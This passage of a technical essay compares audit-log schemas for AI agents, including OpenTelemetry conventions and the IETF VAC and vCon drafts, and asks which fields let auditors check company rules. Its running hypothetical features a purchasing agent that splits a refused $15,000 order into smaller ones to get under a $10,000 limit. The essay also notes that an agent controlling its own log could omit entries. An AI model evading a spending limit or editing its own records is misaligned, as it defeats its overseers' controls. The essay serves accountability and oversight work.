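| Base | – | Each payment equals its order | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| + approvals | Who approved which order, and when | A manager approves every order | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| + refused attempts | The arguments of the refused call and the reason for refusal | No resubmission in parts | 3 of 6 (50%) |
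| + delegation chain | Each link from the employee to the action, with the limits of the authority passed on | The agent stays within its authority; every order traces to a named employee | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| + data class | The kind of data in each outgoing message | No customer data goes to suppliers | 6 of 6 (100%) |

Auditors can check the payment rule using the base schema because it records the arguments of each order (250 units at $30) and each payment request ($7,500 and, we assume, an order number). Zhao observes, however, that the seven minimum audit fields in one current draft internet standard include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect.

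The base log leaves out refused orders, so a program that searches for them will find none. Unless the program can check what the log covers, it will return "comply" when it should return "undecidable". The schema must therefore state what a log covers as well as what each entry contains. *Auditable Agents* has a similar problem with phases, because its measure cannot by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. It suggests explicit markers at the start and end of each phase, but leaves the problem open.

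The rows are not ranked. Adding the delegation chain straight after the base would raise the number of rules settled from one to three. It is probably also the hardest addition to make, because every system that passes authority along has to cooperate.

With the full schema, an auditor can determine that the split order complied with the rules on approvals and payments but broke the rule against resubmission. Whether the agent stayed within its authority still depends on how the retailer worded the limit.

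The percentage also gives every rule equal weight, and it depends on which rules somebody chose to count. A deployer with three decidable rules out of six could add ten trivial ones that it can already decide from its log and report 13 out of 16, or 81%. Anyone who publishes the percentage should also publish the rules.

### Questions that nobody wrote down

Auditors can use the full schema to check all six rules, but not to find out why the agent split the order. The schema combines only the fields needed to check each rule, and none of the rules depends on the agent's reasons.

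Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from causes instead of rules. They look for causes in the system's design, the circumstances of the task, and the agent's errors of observation, understanding, decision or execution. They then match each kind of cause to the information that would reveal it. Their list includes several items that a list of company rules would probably miss, such as how the agent gained access to a tool, what was in a shopping cart before and after the agent used it, and what instructions came with the tool. A designer should therefore list questions about causes alongside the rules.

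Researchers disagree about whether to record the model's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues find it relevant to all three kinds of cause, though they warn that stated reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its output. *Beyond Predictable Paths* also calls for saving it. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models and versions, it may expose private or proprietary information, and vendors' contracts may forbid logging it. These are good reasons to restrict who sees the reasoning, but weaker reasons never to store it, at least where an agent spends money, since in the split order it may be the only evidence of a plan.

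A more radical objection is that nobody should choose the questions in advance. *Is It Time To Version Observability?*, a blog post about software monitoring, criticizes older tools for making engineers decide up front which data to collect and which questions they will be able to ask. It favors "arbitrarily-wide" log events, which hold as many fields as a program can supply and let engineers search them however they like. This is sound advice for a company studying its own software, and it protects against some failures of foresight. But a wide event contains only what the program writing it can access. If approvals are in a separate system, the agent's event will lack them until somebody who knows they matter connects the two. The list of questions is best treated as a minimum, which a deployer may exceed in its own logs. Fields that nobody thought to request remain a problem, because later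 analysis cannot recover data that was never recorded.

### Rules that need judgment

Many rules cannot be checked mechanically, whatever fields the log contains. *Auditable Agents* gives the example that an agent should not disclose information that could identify a customer.

The best measure of how much this matters comes from health care. Garg and colleagues examined all 84 clauses of the HIPAA privacy rule that govern sending patient information, which contain 881 elementary conditions. Of these, 578 need human judgment. For instance, one clause depends on whether a hospital believes a death was suspicious. But the researchers estimated that modest design work, such as standard message formats, would let a program check 402 of the 578. The program could then decide 17 clauses completely and at least 80% of the conditions in another 24. These figures count conditions in the text of the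 law. The share of an auditor's work they represent depends on how often each clause comes up, which the researchers had no data to estimate.

This is fairly encouraging for a schema designer, since much of what seemed to require judgment turned out to require more structure. The "data class" field in the retailer's schema adds such structure, so a program can check whether anything labeled as customer data went to a supplier. But Garg and colleagues caution that a message's tags may not match its contents. A person or program now has to exercise judgment earlier, when applying the label, and an auditor will sometimes need to see the message itself. The rule against resubmission also needs more structure. "In parts" might mean orders for the same item from the same supplier within a week that together reach the refused amount, although an agent that waited eight days would then comply.

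### What each field costs

Storage is the smallest burden. In tests on invented workloads, Bindschaedler and colleagues found that moving from plain logs to their eight-field schema raised the average event size from 272 to 476 bytes, though the file format also changed. For the retailer's 40,000 spans a day, an extra 204 bytes per span would add about 8 megabytes a day. Storing full model inputs and outputs would take far more space.

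*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that retaining everything can expose workers' actions, credentials and private records to developers and auditors who don't need them. It recommends extracting only the minimum evidence that a dispute requires. Starting from auditors' questions helps because it gives each field a stated purpose, and a designer who cannot name the question behind a field has a reason to drop it. *Auditable Agents* answers the complaint about cost with similar measures: schemas limited to what the policies need, redaction, encryption, and hashes in place of full contents. It does not establish which of these would preserve enough detail for an audit.

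Producing a field also takes work, and the amount is hard to estimate in general. The agent's software can record its own tool calls with almost no extra work. Recording a manager's approval requires a connection to another system, and recording a delegation chain may require changes at several companies.

### Whether ordinary observability is enough

Observability is the ability to tell what a running system is doing from its logs, measurements and traces. Many companies already pay for it and might reasonably ask why they need anything else. *Traccia* (2026), which describes a governance platform built on OpenTelemetry, calls observability the foundation for AI governance. *AI Trust OS* (2026) proposes reusing the monitoring data that organizations already collect, arguing that it gives a more complete and current inventory of AI activity than any manually maintained register.

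The claim about inventories is plausible, but discovering that a purchasing agent exists is much easier than deciding whether it broke a rule. *Auditable Agents* argues that a dashboard can record every prompt and tool name but still omit approvals, kinds of data and the caller's identity, and lack any protection against changes. Based on a 2024 survey of 17 tools, the paper concludes that observability tools do not address responsibility or integrity at all.

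Newer evidence supports a milder form of the reply. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies published from 2024 to August 2026. It finds that logging methods commonly capture inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer capture the agent's reasoning or permissions, and they record links between agents inconsistently. Wang, Sun and colleagues argue that this is because software can observe an input or output directly, whereas someone has to deliberately attach a permission to an action. This suggests that better monitoring products alone will not close the gap.

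As a rough test, suppose the retailer uses OpenTelemetry with the opt-in fields switched on, and its ordering tool reports refusals as errors. The trace then contains the arguments of every order and payment request, including the refused order, so an auditor can check the payment rule and the rule against resubmission, but not the other four. The default settings omit the arguments, so with them an auditor could check none of the six rules.

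Engineers can attach any field they like to a span, including an approval or a principal, so it would be wasteful to build a separate logging system for this information. Bindschaedler and colleagues also found a practical advantage in giving such facts their own fields. In one of their simulated incidents, a text search of plain logs for a safety check returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a query on the structured field returned just the relevant event. The researchers wrote the queries themselves and did not compare their system with a mature audit product, so the size of the difference means little. Logs with these added fields go beyond ordinary observability, however, and if each company chooses its own fields, an outside auditor cannot compare the logs.

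## Comparing the log formats now on offer

Vendors can choose among several published formats instead of inventing their own fields. OpenTelemetry wrote its conventions for developers who run and debug software. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, have drafted other formats to serve as evidence. Many agent products also write logs in their own formats. As of late 2026, all the published formats are unfinished, and none of the three compared field by field below has a named field for a manager's approval.

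### OpenTelemetry and its defaults

In an OpenTelemetry trace, an "invoke_agent" span covers an agent's run, with the spans for model calls and tool calls under it. When several agents share a task, an "invoke_workflow" span can group their runs. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, only software that can reliably tell a group of agents from a single one should report the workflow span. The CrewAI framework should report it because CrewAI has a separate concept of a "crew" of agents. The ADK framework should report an ordinary agent span instead because its workflows are themselves agents. An auditor who searched for workflow spans would therefore find a multi-agent task in CrewAI's logs but miss the same task in ADK's.

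The requirement levels in OpenTelemetry suit a developer better than an auditor. Of its 28 fields for a model call, two are required, seven are required under some condition, 15 are recommended and four are opt-in. The recommended fields include the model's temperature setting and the number of tokens read from a cache, which help a developer tune quality or cost. The four opt-in fields hold the instructions, the messages sent to the model, its replies and the definitions of the tools it could use, so the log omits the model's inputs and outputs by default.

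A deployer can put that content on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing before release. Alternatively, it can store the content elsewhere and put a reference on the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data. External storage has an advantage for audits because the code that uploads the content should run whether or not sampling keeps the span. A retailer that kept one trace in ten could still keep every message to and from the model, including the one that reported the refusal. But the project has not settled how a span should refer to stored content, and its documentation has only a "TODO" on the subject. Each vendor will therefore have to devise its own link, and if the sampler drops a span, there will be no link to that span's stored messages.

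Tool spans also depend on the deployer's programmers. Applications often run tools in their own code, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for any calls that automatic instrumentation misses. If nobody did this for the ordering tool, the retailer's trace would have no tool span for the refused order or the two that followed.

The field names are still changing. The conventions for generative AI have the status "Development", and Greptime (2026), a vendor's history of them, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name. Version 1.38 added details of tool calls, and version 1.41 added the workflow span and separated remote agents from those running in the caller's process.

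OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says products built on version 1.36 or earlier should keep their old field names by default and offer a setting that turns on the latest ones. This protects companies' existing dashboards, but two vendors can both follow the instructions and record the same fact under different names. If the retailer's vendor started with version 1.36 and the supplier's vendor with 1.41, a search for gen_ai.provider.name would find only the records from the supplier's agent.

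According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the project moved these conventions into a separate repository in June 2026 so that they could change on their own schedule. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* page marks the old fields as moved, and its *Moved* page directs readers to the new repository. As of August 21, the new repository had no official release, and its front page had a "TODO" in place of the OpenTelemetry schema URL, the address software uses to identify which version of the names a record uses.

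Wang works for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway that exports OpenTelemetry data, so the company gains if others adopt the conventions. Even so, Wang advises engineers not to assume the names have settled, and notes that two teams can emit valid OpenTelemetry and still disagree about what a model call means. A deployer that uses these conventions should record in every trace which version it used, because an auditor may open the log years after the agent wrote it.

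### A record designed as evidence

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), an IETF Internet-Draft, defines VAC, a format that stores an agent's whole session as one document. The document identifies the model and its provider, then lists the session's entries. Each entry is a message, a tool call, a tool result, a passage of reasoning or a system event, such as a change of permissions. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it is not a standard. It lasts at most six months unless its authors replace it.

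A VAC tool-call entry must include the tool's name and input, and a result entry must include the output. The figure of 500 units would therefore be recorded by default, whereas OpenTelemetry records it only if someone turns on a setting. However, the list of entries may be empty, and the draft advises products to let deployers choose which types of entry to record, so a retailer could leave out every tool call and still produce a valid VAC record.

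Birkholz and colleagues reviewed eleven laws, standards and guidance documents, from the EU AI Act to the payment card industry's security rules, and found eleven categories of requirement that all or most of them share. Their schema does not always meet these requirements. They report that most of the frameworks require precise times for each event, but the schema makes the timestamp optional in every type of entry. The draft is also inconsistent about units, giving numeric times in seconds in one passage and in milliseconds in another. A program that reads times as milliseconds would date a refusal logged in seconds in September 2026 to January 1970.

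The draft has a bigger gap in how it identifies people. It cites a provision of the AI Act that requires the logs of certain biometric systems to identify the people who verified the results. To meet such requirements, it offers a "contributor" field, which can be "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown". The field has no place for a person's name, and it applies only to lines in a file. The manager who approved the two small orders could be recorded as "human" at best, and only if the approval had changed a file.

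The label "user" causes a similar problem, because the draft applies it both to a person's input and to input from another agent. In the supplier's record, an order from the retailer's agent would have the same label as an order typed by an employee.

These choices make more sense for coding agents, which the draft was evidently written for. Its sample tools run commands and edit files, and it has fields for the working directory and the source code version. The basic entries for tool calls and results would also work for a purchase, but a vendor would have to add the fields that connect the purchase to people.

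Nearly every part of a VAC record accepts extra fields under any name. VAC has no counterpart to HL7's reserved letter Z or to the address that identifies each FHIR extension. Two vendors could both add an "approved_by" field, one for the manager's name and the other for the name of an automatic check.

Signing a VAC record is optional, and the format's documents differ on what a signature proves. Slides for an IETF meeting in March 2026 promised cryptographic proof that "recorded = actual behavior". The draft says only that a valid signature shows who produced the record and does not guarantee that the contents are true. *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, a later set of IETF slides, agrees with the draft. The draft is right, since an agent that controls its own recording can omit an entry before anyone signs. The draft has a field that identifies the recording tool separately from the agent,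 which would help an auditor judge this risk, but the field is optional.

The first version of the draft was set to expire on August 29, 2026. In March the IETF was asked to form a small working group devoted to the format, with an existing group on conversation records as the second choice. The draft was presented to that group in July. The minutes (IETF, 2026) record a suggestion that the group widen its scope to cover agent sessions after finishing its current work, but no decision to adopt the draft. The draft already has some influence, since at least three other drafts cite it, according to the IETF's *References to draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations*.

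### Putting the agent's record inside a conversation

The working group for vCon held the July meeting. vCon, short for "virtualized conversation", is a format for storing conversations such as calls to a contact center. *vCon Agent Session* (McCarthy-Howe, 2026) proposes storing an agent's VAC record inside a vCon, next to the conversation the agent took part in. The draft is dated May 20, 2026, and was set to expire on November 21. Like VAC, it was written by individuals rather than a working group.

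A vCon lists the parties to a conversation. Each agent must have its own entry with the role "agent", and the person who instructed it is another party. This gives the retailer somewhere to put an employee's name, which VAC does not. But an entry only shows that somebody took part in the conversation, not whether the agent was acting on that person's authority or whether the person had authority to give.

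The container also requires a conversation, because the agent's trace must reference the parts of the dialog it relates to. A purchasing agent that reorders stock every night may not have had a dialog with anyone. A vendor could record the scheduled instruction as a message, but the record would then list the timer as a participant.

McCarthy-Howe designed the extension so that software without support for it can safely ignore the agent's trace. This is convenient for a contact center, but there is a risk that an auditor's software could display the conversation and omit the refused order without warning. The writer of a vCon can prevent this by listing the extension as critical, which the draft recommends when, for example, the trace holds the only record of an authorizing tool call. However, the organization that writes the record decides whether to do so, and a retailer under investigation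 would have little reason to draw attention to the trace.

At the July meeting, Jonathan Rosenberg argued for combining the two formats more closely. According to the IETF minutes, he pointed out that human agents also reason and use tools, for instance when they submit a form in a customer database, so vCon should treat reasoning and tool use as basic parts of any conversation. This would suit the split order well, because the agent's order and the manager's approval could then be the same kind of entry, made by different parties. Ben Curtis asked whether the record should include the system prompt and the list of available tools. Including the system prompt could matter a great deal to the retailer, because the agent may have learned of the $10,000 limit there.

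Two other drafts from May 2026 focus on the log's operator. In IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that runs the log signs each statement, so an agent cannot forge its own audit trail. This does not protect the record from the retailer if the retailer runs the platform. IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) describes how to combine several kinds of evidence and suggests that VAC could supply the record of interactions. That is a sensible role for VAC, but another record would be needed to cover delegation.

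### The products' own logs

VAC has labels for the native logs of five products: Claude, Gemini, Codex, OpenCode and Cursor. Birkholz and colleagues wanted a format that vendors could translate such logs into, and many of its options exist because the products differ in their details. Some products write times as text and others as numbers. A session identifier may be random or a hash. One product puts its tool calls inside the agent's message, while another lists them separately. Products also report different sets of token counts, so VAC makes them all optional.

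Products differ most in how they record the agent's reasoning. Some do not expose it, some store it as readable text, and some encrypt it. When it is encrypted, a VAC record can contain a reasoning entry with an empty text field and a block of data that only the vendor can decrypt. The retailer might then have to ask its vendor why the agent split the order, even if it has kept the log carefully.

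Translating the native logs would not add the manager's approvals, which are in a separate system.

### The refused order in three formats

OpenTelemetry records the refused order as one tool span, and the text of the refusal normally appears in the next call to the model. The values below are invented, and the example assumes the retailer has turned on the opt-in fields.

```
{ "name": "execute_tool place_order",
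  "attributes": {
    "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
    "gen_ai.tool.name": "place_order",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_0193",
    "error.type": "order_limit_exceeded",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.arguments":
      { "quantity": 500, "unit_price": 30 } } }

{ "name": "chat model-x",
  "attributes": {
    "gen_ai.operation.name": "chat",
    "gen_ai.provider.name": "vendor-a",
    "gen_ai.request.model": "model-x",
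    "gen_ai.input.messages": [ { "role": "tool", "parts": [
      { "type": "tool_call_response", "id": "call_0193",
        "result": "Refused: $15,000 is over the $10,000 limit" }
    ] } ] } }
```

The second span is necessary because OpenTelemetry defines the result field on a tool span only for successful calls. The error field cannot hold the refusal message either, because it is meant for a short list of recurring codes. To find out what the agent learned from the refusal, an auditor has to find the next model call and match the identifier call_0193. If the opt-in fields are off, the log omits both the message and the arguments.

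In VAC, the call and its result are consecutive entries in one session:

```
{ "version": "3.0.0-draft",
  "id": "record-5521",
  "session": {
    "session-id": "7d20…e1",
    "agent-meta": { "model-id": "model-x",
                    "model-provider": "vendor-a" },
    "entries": [
      { "type": "tool-call", "name": "place_order",
        "input": { "quantity": 500, "unit_price": 30 },
        "call-id": "call_0193",
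        "timestamp": "2026-09-21T09:14:02.110Z" },
      { "type": "tool-result",
        "output": "Refused: $15,000 is over the $10,000 limit",
        "call-id": "call_0193", "is-error": true }
    ] } }
```

The VAC record is easier to read than OpenTelemetry's, and it is more useful when a tool returns a refusal as an ordinary message. OpenTelemetry's default record of that refusal looks like a success, but the VAC result entry would still contain the sentence about the limit. However, the call-id, timestamp and error flag are all optional in VAC. A record without them would still be valid, but an auditor could not tell when the refusal happened or, if the agent had made several calls at once, which call was refused.

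The vCon version wraps the same record in a list of parties:

```
{ "extensions": ["agent_session"],
  "critical": ["agent_session"],
  "parties": [
    { "name": "Employee who set the task" },
    { "name": "Purchasing agent", "role": "agent",
      "meta": { "agent_session": {
        "model_id": "model-x", "provider": "vendor-a" } } }
  ],
  "dialog": [ (the employee's instruction) ],
  "analysis": [
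    { "type": "agent_trace", "dialog": [0],
      "vendor": "vendor-a", "product": "model-x",
      "schema": "(address of the VAC specification)",
      "encoding": "json",
      "body": "(the VAC record above, as one string)" }
  ] }
```

The "body" line holds the whole VAC record as a single string. Software has to unpack that string before it can search for refused orders, so a query across a year of purchases would require unpacking one for every session.

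### The fields side by side

In the table, "optional" includes fields that a format requires only under some condition, and "absent" means the format defines no field for that purpose. All three formats let vendors add their own fields.

| Field | OpenTelemetry | VAC | vCon containing a VAC record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refused attempts | Optional: a failed span must give an error code, but the arguments are opt-in | Optional: a recorded call must include its input, but the error flag is optional | Optional, as in VAC |
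| Approvals | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Principal | Absent | Absent | Absent, though a person can be listed as a party |
| Delegation | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Reasoning | Optional: opt-in, if the model returns it in its output | Optional, and possibly encrypted | Optional, and possibly encrypted or redacted |
| Tool result | Optional: opt-in, and only for successful calls | Optional: a result entry must include the output | Optional, as in VAC |
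| Model version | Optional: required on agent and model spans if available | Required | Required |
| Signature | Absent | Optional | Optional: one signature covers the whole vCon |

The rows for approvals, principal and delegation matter most for accountability, and all three are empty. Parent spans in OpenTelemetry and nested entries in VAC can show that one agent called another, but not what authority the first agent was entitled to delegate, which the retailer's rule about delegated authority depends on. The slides in IETF's *Verifiable Agent Conversations* include a "human principal" in a diagram of what the record must capture, but the schema has no field for one.

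VAC lets the retailer check the same two of its six rules as OpenTelemetry with the opt-in fields on. These are the rules on payments and resubmission, and checking them with VAC requires the retailer to record tool calls. A vCon might allow a third check, that every order traces to a named employee, if it lists the person who set the task as a party. None of the three formats lets the retailer check the rules on approvals, delegated authority and customer data.

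VAC's main advantage over OpenTelemetry is that it includes more content by default. A company can get most of the same content from OpenTelemetry by turning on its opt-in fields. Designers have to look elsewhere for fields that both formats lack. The eight-field schema by Bindschaedler and colleagues, for example, covers approvals and policy checks.

### What gets lost in translation

A retailer with years of OpenTelemetry traces might want to convert them to VAC for an audit. With the default settings, its tool spans contain no arguments, but VAC requires an input for every tool call. The converter has to supply something, and an empty value would pass a format check. An auditor then could not tell whether an order was placed without a quantity or the quantity was never recorded. Blank fields in HL7 version 2 create the same ambiguity, but it is worse here because the converted record appears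 to meet a stricter standard than the original. A converter should explicitly mark missing values as "not recorded", but VAC does not define a marker for this.

The formats also identify providers differently. For a model made by OpenAI and hosted by Microsoft, OpenTelemetry has the provider value "azure.ai.openai". VAC has a field for the model's provider and gives "openai" as an example. A converter that follows this example removes Microsoft, which may hold its own logs, from the record. OpenTelemetry's value can also name the wrong provider, because it is based on the information available to the recording software, and many companies offer their models through an interface that OpenAI designed.

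OpenTelemetry also separates the model the agent requested from the one that answered. In its examples, the first is "gpt-4" and the second is "gpt-4-0613". VAC has one main field for the model, so a converter has to choose which name to put there. The dated name is more useful to an investigator, who may need to know whether the vendor updated the model between the refused order and a later test.

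Converting a VAC record to OpenTelemetry invalidates its signature, because the signature is valid only for the unaltered record. The input and output of each tool call, which are required in VAC, become opt-in fields in OpenTelemetry, and a later system in the chain may drop them.

Mismatches appear even in McCarthy-Howe's draft, which carries the VAC record without translating it. Its example of an embedded record has a field called "session-trace" where VAC has "session". For files that an agent changed, it gives the contributor as "agent", which is not one of the four values VAC allows. The author will probably correct these first-draft slips. But they occurred between two drafts published three months apart by people working together, and converters written by competing vendors are likely to contain more.

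The safest course is to keep the original log and treat every translation as a working copy. The vCon draft lets the writer attach the original signed VAC record, and a deployer can do the same with its native logs or OpenTelemetry traces. The deployer should also record which version of which tool made the conversion, since the recording tool's version affects the translation, as Birkholz and colleagues warn. An auditor can then query the working copy and check the original whenever a field looks empty or a name looks wrong.

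## Choosing core fields, extensions and action codes, and testing vendors against them

Neither OpenTelemetry nor the IETF drafts define a field for a manager's approval, so somebody will have to add one. The field would apply to every conforming record if it were added to the core, and to one sector or use if it were added to a profile. An extension field would bind only the vendor that defined it.

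### How much to require

A core with few required fields is the easiest for vendors to adopt. But OpenTelemetry requires only two of its 28 fields for a model call, so two products can conform and still share almost nothing that an auditor needs. At the other extreme, few companies can afford to implement an exhaustive model like HL7's version 3.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes a small set of core fields that sector profiles can extend. Every event has an ID, a time, the system, the actor and the event type, plus identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. A "details" field holds everything else, two hashes link each event to the one before it, and a signature is optional. A profile can add required fields and constraints. In the paper's example, a profile for high-risk systems might require an approval event before any deployment is complete.

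The structure is sound, but the paper deals with models rather than purchases, so its core has a dataset ID but no field for an outcome or a principal. The quantity, price and refusal would go into "details", where each vendor could arrange them as it liked. A schema's strictness therefore depends less on how many core fields it has than on how much a vendor can put into a free-form field and still conform.

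For agent actions, the retailer's six rules suggest a core of about ten fields. The values below are invented.

| Core field | Value for the refused order |
| --- | --- |
| Schema version | 1.0 |
| Record ID and parent ID | 41ac…09, under b6f3…72 |
| Start and end time | 09:14:02.110 to 09:14:02.348 |
| Agent and version | Purchasing agent, 3.2 |
| Principal and delegation chain | A named buyer, with the limits passed on at each link |
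| Action code and the tool's own name | Commit to buy; place_order |
| Arguments | 500 units at $30 |
| Outcome | Refused |
| Rule applied and its version | $10,000 limit, version 4 |
| Approval | None |

An auditor could check five of the six rules with these fields. The sixth rule also needs the data class, which belongs in a profile for companies that hold personal data.

None of the formats compared earlier has all ten required fields. Vendors could still meet the requirement without much work if each field can hold either a value or a stated reason for having none, such as "not applicable", "not recorded" or "withheld". A small vendor could then conform at once by writing "not recorded" for approvals. Some vendors would no doubt keep giving that answer for years, but a buyer could see the gap, and a profile for payments could disallow it.

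A profile is safe only if every record that satisfies it also satisfies the core. The profile can add requirements to the core but not relax any, so software written for the core can read every record that meets the profile. A deployer that falls under two profiles needs records that satisfy both, and there may not be any. For example, if a financial profile requires the full arguments of every order and a privacy profile forbids storing them, no record of an order can satisfy both.

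Another problem with the high-risk example is that it turns a rule about records into a rule about conduct. If a company deploys a model without approval, an accurate log of the event violates the profile, and the company could make the log valid by leaving the deployment out. A logging profile should require an approval field but accept "none" as its value, so that an auditor can decide whether the company was allowed to deploy without approval.

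### Registering extensions

Some facts will fit neither the core nor any profile. For example, a vendor whose agents negotiate prices may want to log every counteroffer. If vendors can invent field names freely, readers will have the same trouble they had with HL7's Z-segments. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) describes in-house logging code that stores token counts under made-up names and labels fields with internal jargon. Groves is an engineer at Datadog, a monitoring company that receives such data from its customers.

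To register an extension, a vendor would publish its name, type, meaning and allowed values at a permanent address. OpenTelemetry's *Observability by Design* introduces existing software for this, an open-source tool called Weaver that reads field definitions from a file and lets a company build its own on top of the official ones. The sample file, for a to-do app, imports some official definitions, adds an event for deleted items with a "delete.reason" field, and makes the official user ID field required. The monitoring vendor Honeycomb works with three layers of definitions: OpenTelemetry's, its own and its customers'.

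Registration should be quick, or vendors will avoid it. The registrar only needs to check that the name is unused and the definition is complete, without judging whether the field is a good idea. Vendors could still use unregistered fields for experiments, as long as a prefix marks them as unregistered and they never replace a core field.

Extensions can also become part of the standard. According to Groves, version 1.38 of OpenTelemetry's conventions adopted the evaluation fields from Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents. For agent logs, a field should probably move into the core when an auditor needs it to answer a question and two independent vendors have implemented it with the same meaning. Requiring two vendors to agree tests whether the definition is clear enough for people who didn't write it to follow.

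A program can usually ignore an extension it doesn't recognize, unless the extension changes the meaning of the rest of the record. For example, if a vendor added a field called "dry_run" to mark orders that its agent only simulated, a program that skipped the field would count those orders as real purchases. FHIR has a separate class of "modifier" extensions for such cases, and a receiver that doesn't support one must not process the data as though it did. An agent schema could do the same. The field's registered definition, not the deployer, would state whether it can change the meaning of the rest of the record. An audit program that found an unknown field of this kind would return "undecidable" for any rule that depends on the record. It would keep and list all other unknown fields.

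Any software that handles the log on its way to the auditor should also be required to keep its fields. Groves found that adapters for two products, Langfuse and OpenInference, remove the standard "gen_ai" fields and rewrite the data under names of their own.

### When a field changes its name

OpenTelemetry replaced the field gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name, which can cause an audit to miss records. Suppose a deployer has logged 1,000 calls to xAI models, 600 under the old field and 400 under the new one. An auditor who searches gen_ai.provider.name for "x_ai" gets 400 results and no error message. Searching both fields for "x_ai" still returns only 400, because OpenTelemetry also changed the value from "xai" to "x_ai".

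Some software causes the opposite error. Groves notes that LiteLLM, a library for calling models from many providers, writes both the old field and the new one. An auditor who added the totals for the two fields would count those calls twice.

OpenTelemetry recommends that older products keep using the old names until the deployer sets the environment variable OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN to "gen_ai_latest_experimental". The software should then write the newest names it supports and stop writing the old ones.

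This arrangement suits dashboards better than audits. What counts as "latest" changes, so the same setting can produce different fields after a routine software update. Old names can also persist for a long time because no one has to switch. In May 2026, OpenTelemetry's own Python libraries still wrote a schema derived from version 1.28 by default, although the setting turns on their version 1.37 output, which Groves rated as the cleanest available.

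Renaming has caused problems in better established parts of OpenTelemetry. Gurumurthy and Querel (2025), in *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions and How to Avoid Broken Observability*, report that changes to the conventions for web requests and deployments disrupted Datadog's clients. Datadog then worked with other contributors on a processor that translates between versions.

The translation uses a method from OpenTelemetry's *Telemetry Schemas*. The software that writes a record includes the address of the schema version it used. That address leads to a file listing the changes between versions, which a program can apply to convert the record. In OpenTelemetry's example, a span written under version 1.2.0 has a field called "deployment.environment", and a translator renames it "environment" for a database that expects version 1.1.0. Nobody may alter a schema file after publication, so an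 auditor could use it years later.

OpenTelemetry deliberately limits the method to the most common kinds of change, and the files don't define every valid value, so the change from "xai" to "x_ai" may need its own conversion table. The method also doesn't work without the address, which the generative AI conventions still lacked in August 2026.

Many companies rename log fields before storing them. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) recommends doing this in the Collector, a program that sits between an application and the database, because the same fact can arrive under several names. Renaming makes searching easier, but the auditor then depends on the deployer's renaming rules, so the deployer should keep those rules with the log.

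Weaver stops contributors to OpenTelemetry's official list of fields from removing a field, changing its type or unit, or altering a listed value after defining it. An agent schema should adopt these rules and add two more. Nobody should reuse a retired name for a new meaning, and old definitions should stay available for as long as anyone has to keep logs that use them.

### Shared codes for actions

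Even with stable field names, two vendors can use the same word in a field to mean different things. Suppose two suppliers of record-keeping software each offer agents a tool called "delete", and both log its use under that name. The first vendor's tool moves a record to an archive, where the deployer can restore it for 30 days, while the second vendor's tool erases it permanently. If a company forbids permanent erasure without approval, searching the logs for "delete" would wrongly flag the first vendor's tool and miss a third vendor's tool that erases records under the name "purge".

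OpenTelemetry's list of operations has nine values, and a payment, an email and a deletion all fall under "execute_tool". Vendors cannot substitute their own codes, because OpenTelemetry allows custom values only where no listed value applies. In the log, these actions differ only by the tool's name and description, which the tool's developer chooses.

Laboratories faced the same problem because each had its own codes for tests. LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes), which the Regenstrief Institute started in 1994, gives each kind of test a public code. Up to six parts define each code: the substance, the property measured, the timing, the specimen, the scale and sometimes the method. The code 1554-5 in the glucose result shown earlier means glucose after a 12-hour fast, measured as a mass concentration at one point in time in serum or plasma, and reported as a number. The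 code 2345-7 is the same except that it doesn't specify a fast. If a laboratory used 2345-7 for its fasting test, the code would be valid, but the result would no longer show that the patient had fasted, which a doctor needs to know.

Each laboratory has to match its own tests to the catalog, and the matches vary. *Success and Challenges Querying OMOP-transformed EHR Data from Different Healthcare Organizations* (Purmal, Matheny and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two health systems in San Francisco, one run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and the other by the University of California (UCSF). Both had converted their records to OMOP, a common data model for studying patient data from many hospitals. The team compiled a list of codes by searching the VA's data for words, then used the codes to query both systems.

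At UCSF, searching by code found far fewer tests, procedures and visits than searching by word. Of the three LOINC codes listed for hemoglobin A1c, a diabetes test, two returned nothing in either system and the third returned seven results, all at the VA. UCSF may not have run the test on these patients, or it may have coded it differently. The researchers could not check the charts at both places. The query covered only five patients, too few to estimate an error rate for LOINC, but it shows that using the same catalog does not guarantee that two systems will code records the same way.

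Purmal and colleagues also cite an earlier study with a closer parallel to "delete". In that study's OMOP data, "medication exposure" at a VA system meant that a pharmacy had dispensed a drug, while at Partners, another health system, it meant that a doctor had ordered one. A patient who never collected the prescription would count as exposed at Partners but not at the VA.

An action code could follow LOINC and build its meaning from parts:

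| Part of the code | First vendor's "delete" | Second vendor's "delete" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect | Remove from normal use | Erase |
| Object | Business record | Business record |
| Reversible | Yes, by the deployer for 30 days | No |
| Reach | Deployer's own systems | Deployer's own systems |

A search for irreversible erasures would then find the second vendor's tool and the "purge" tool, but not the first vendor's tool. The reach of an action matters in other cases, such as when distinguishing an internal message from one sent to a supplier.

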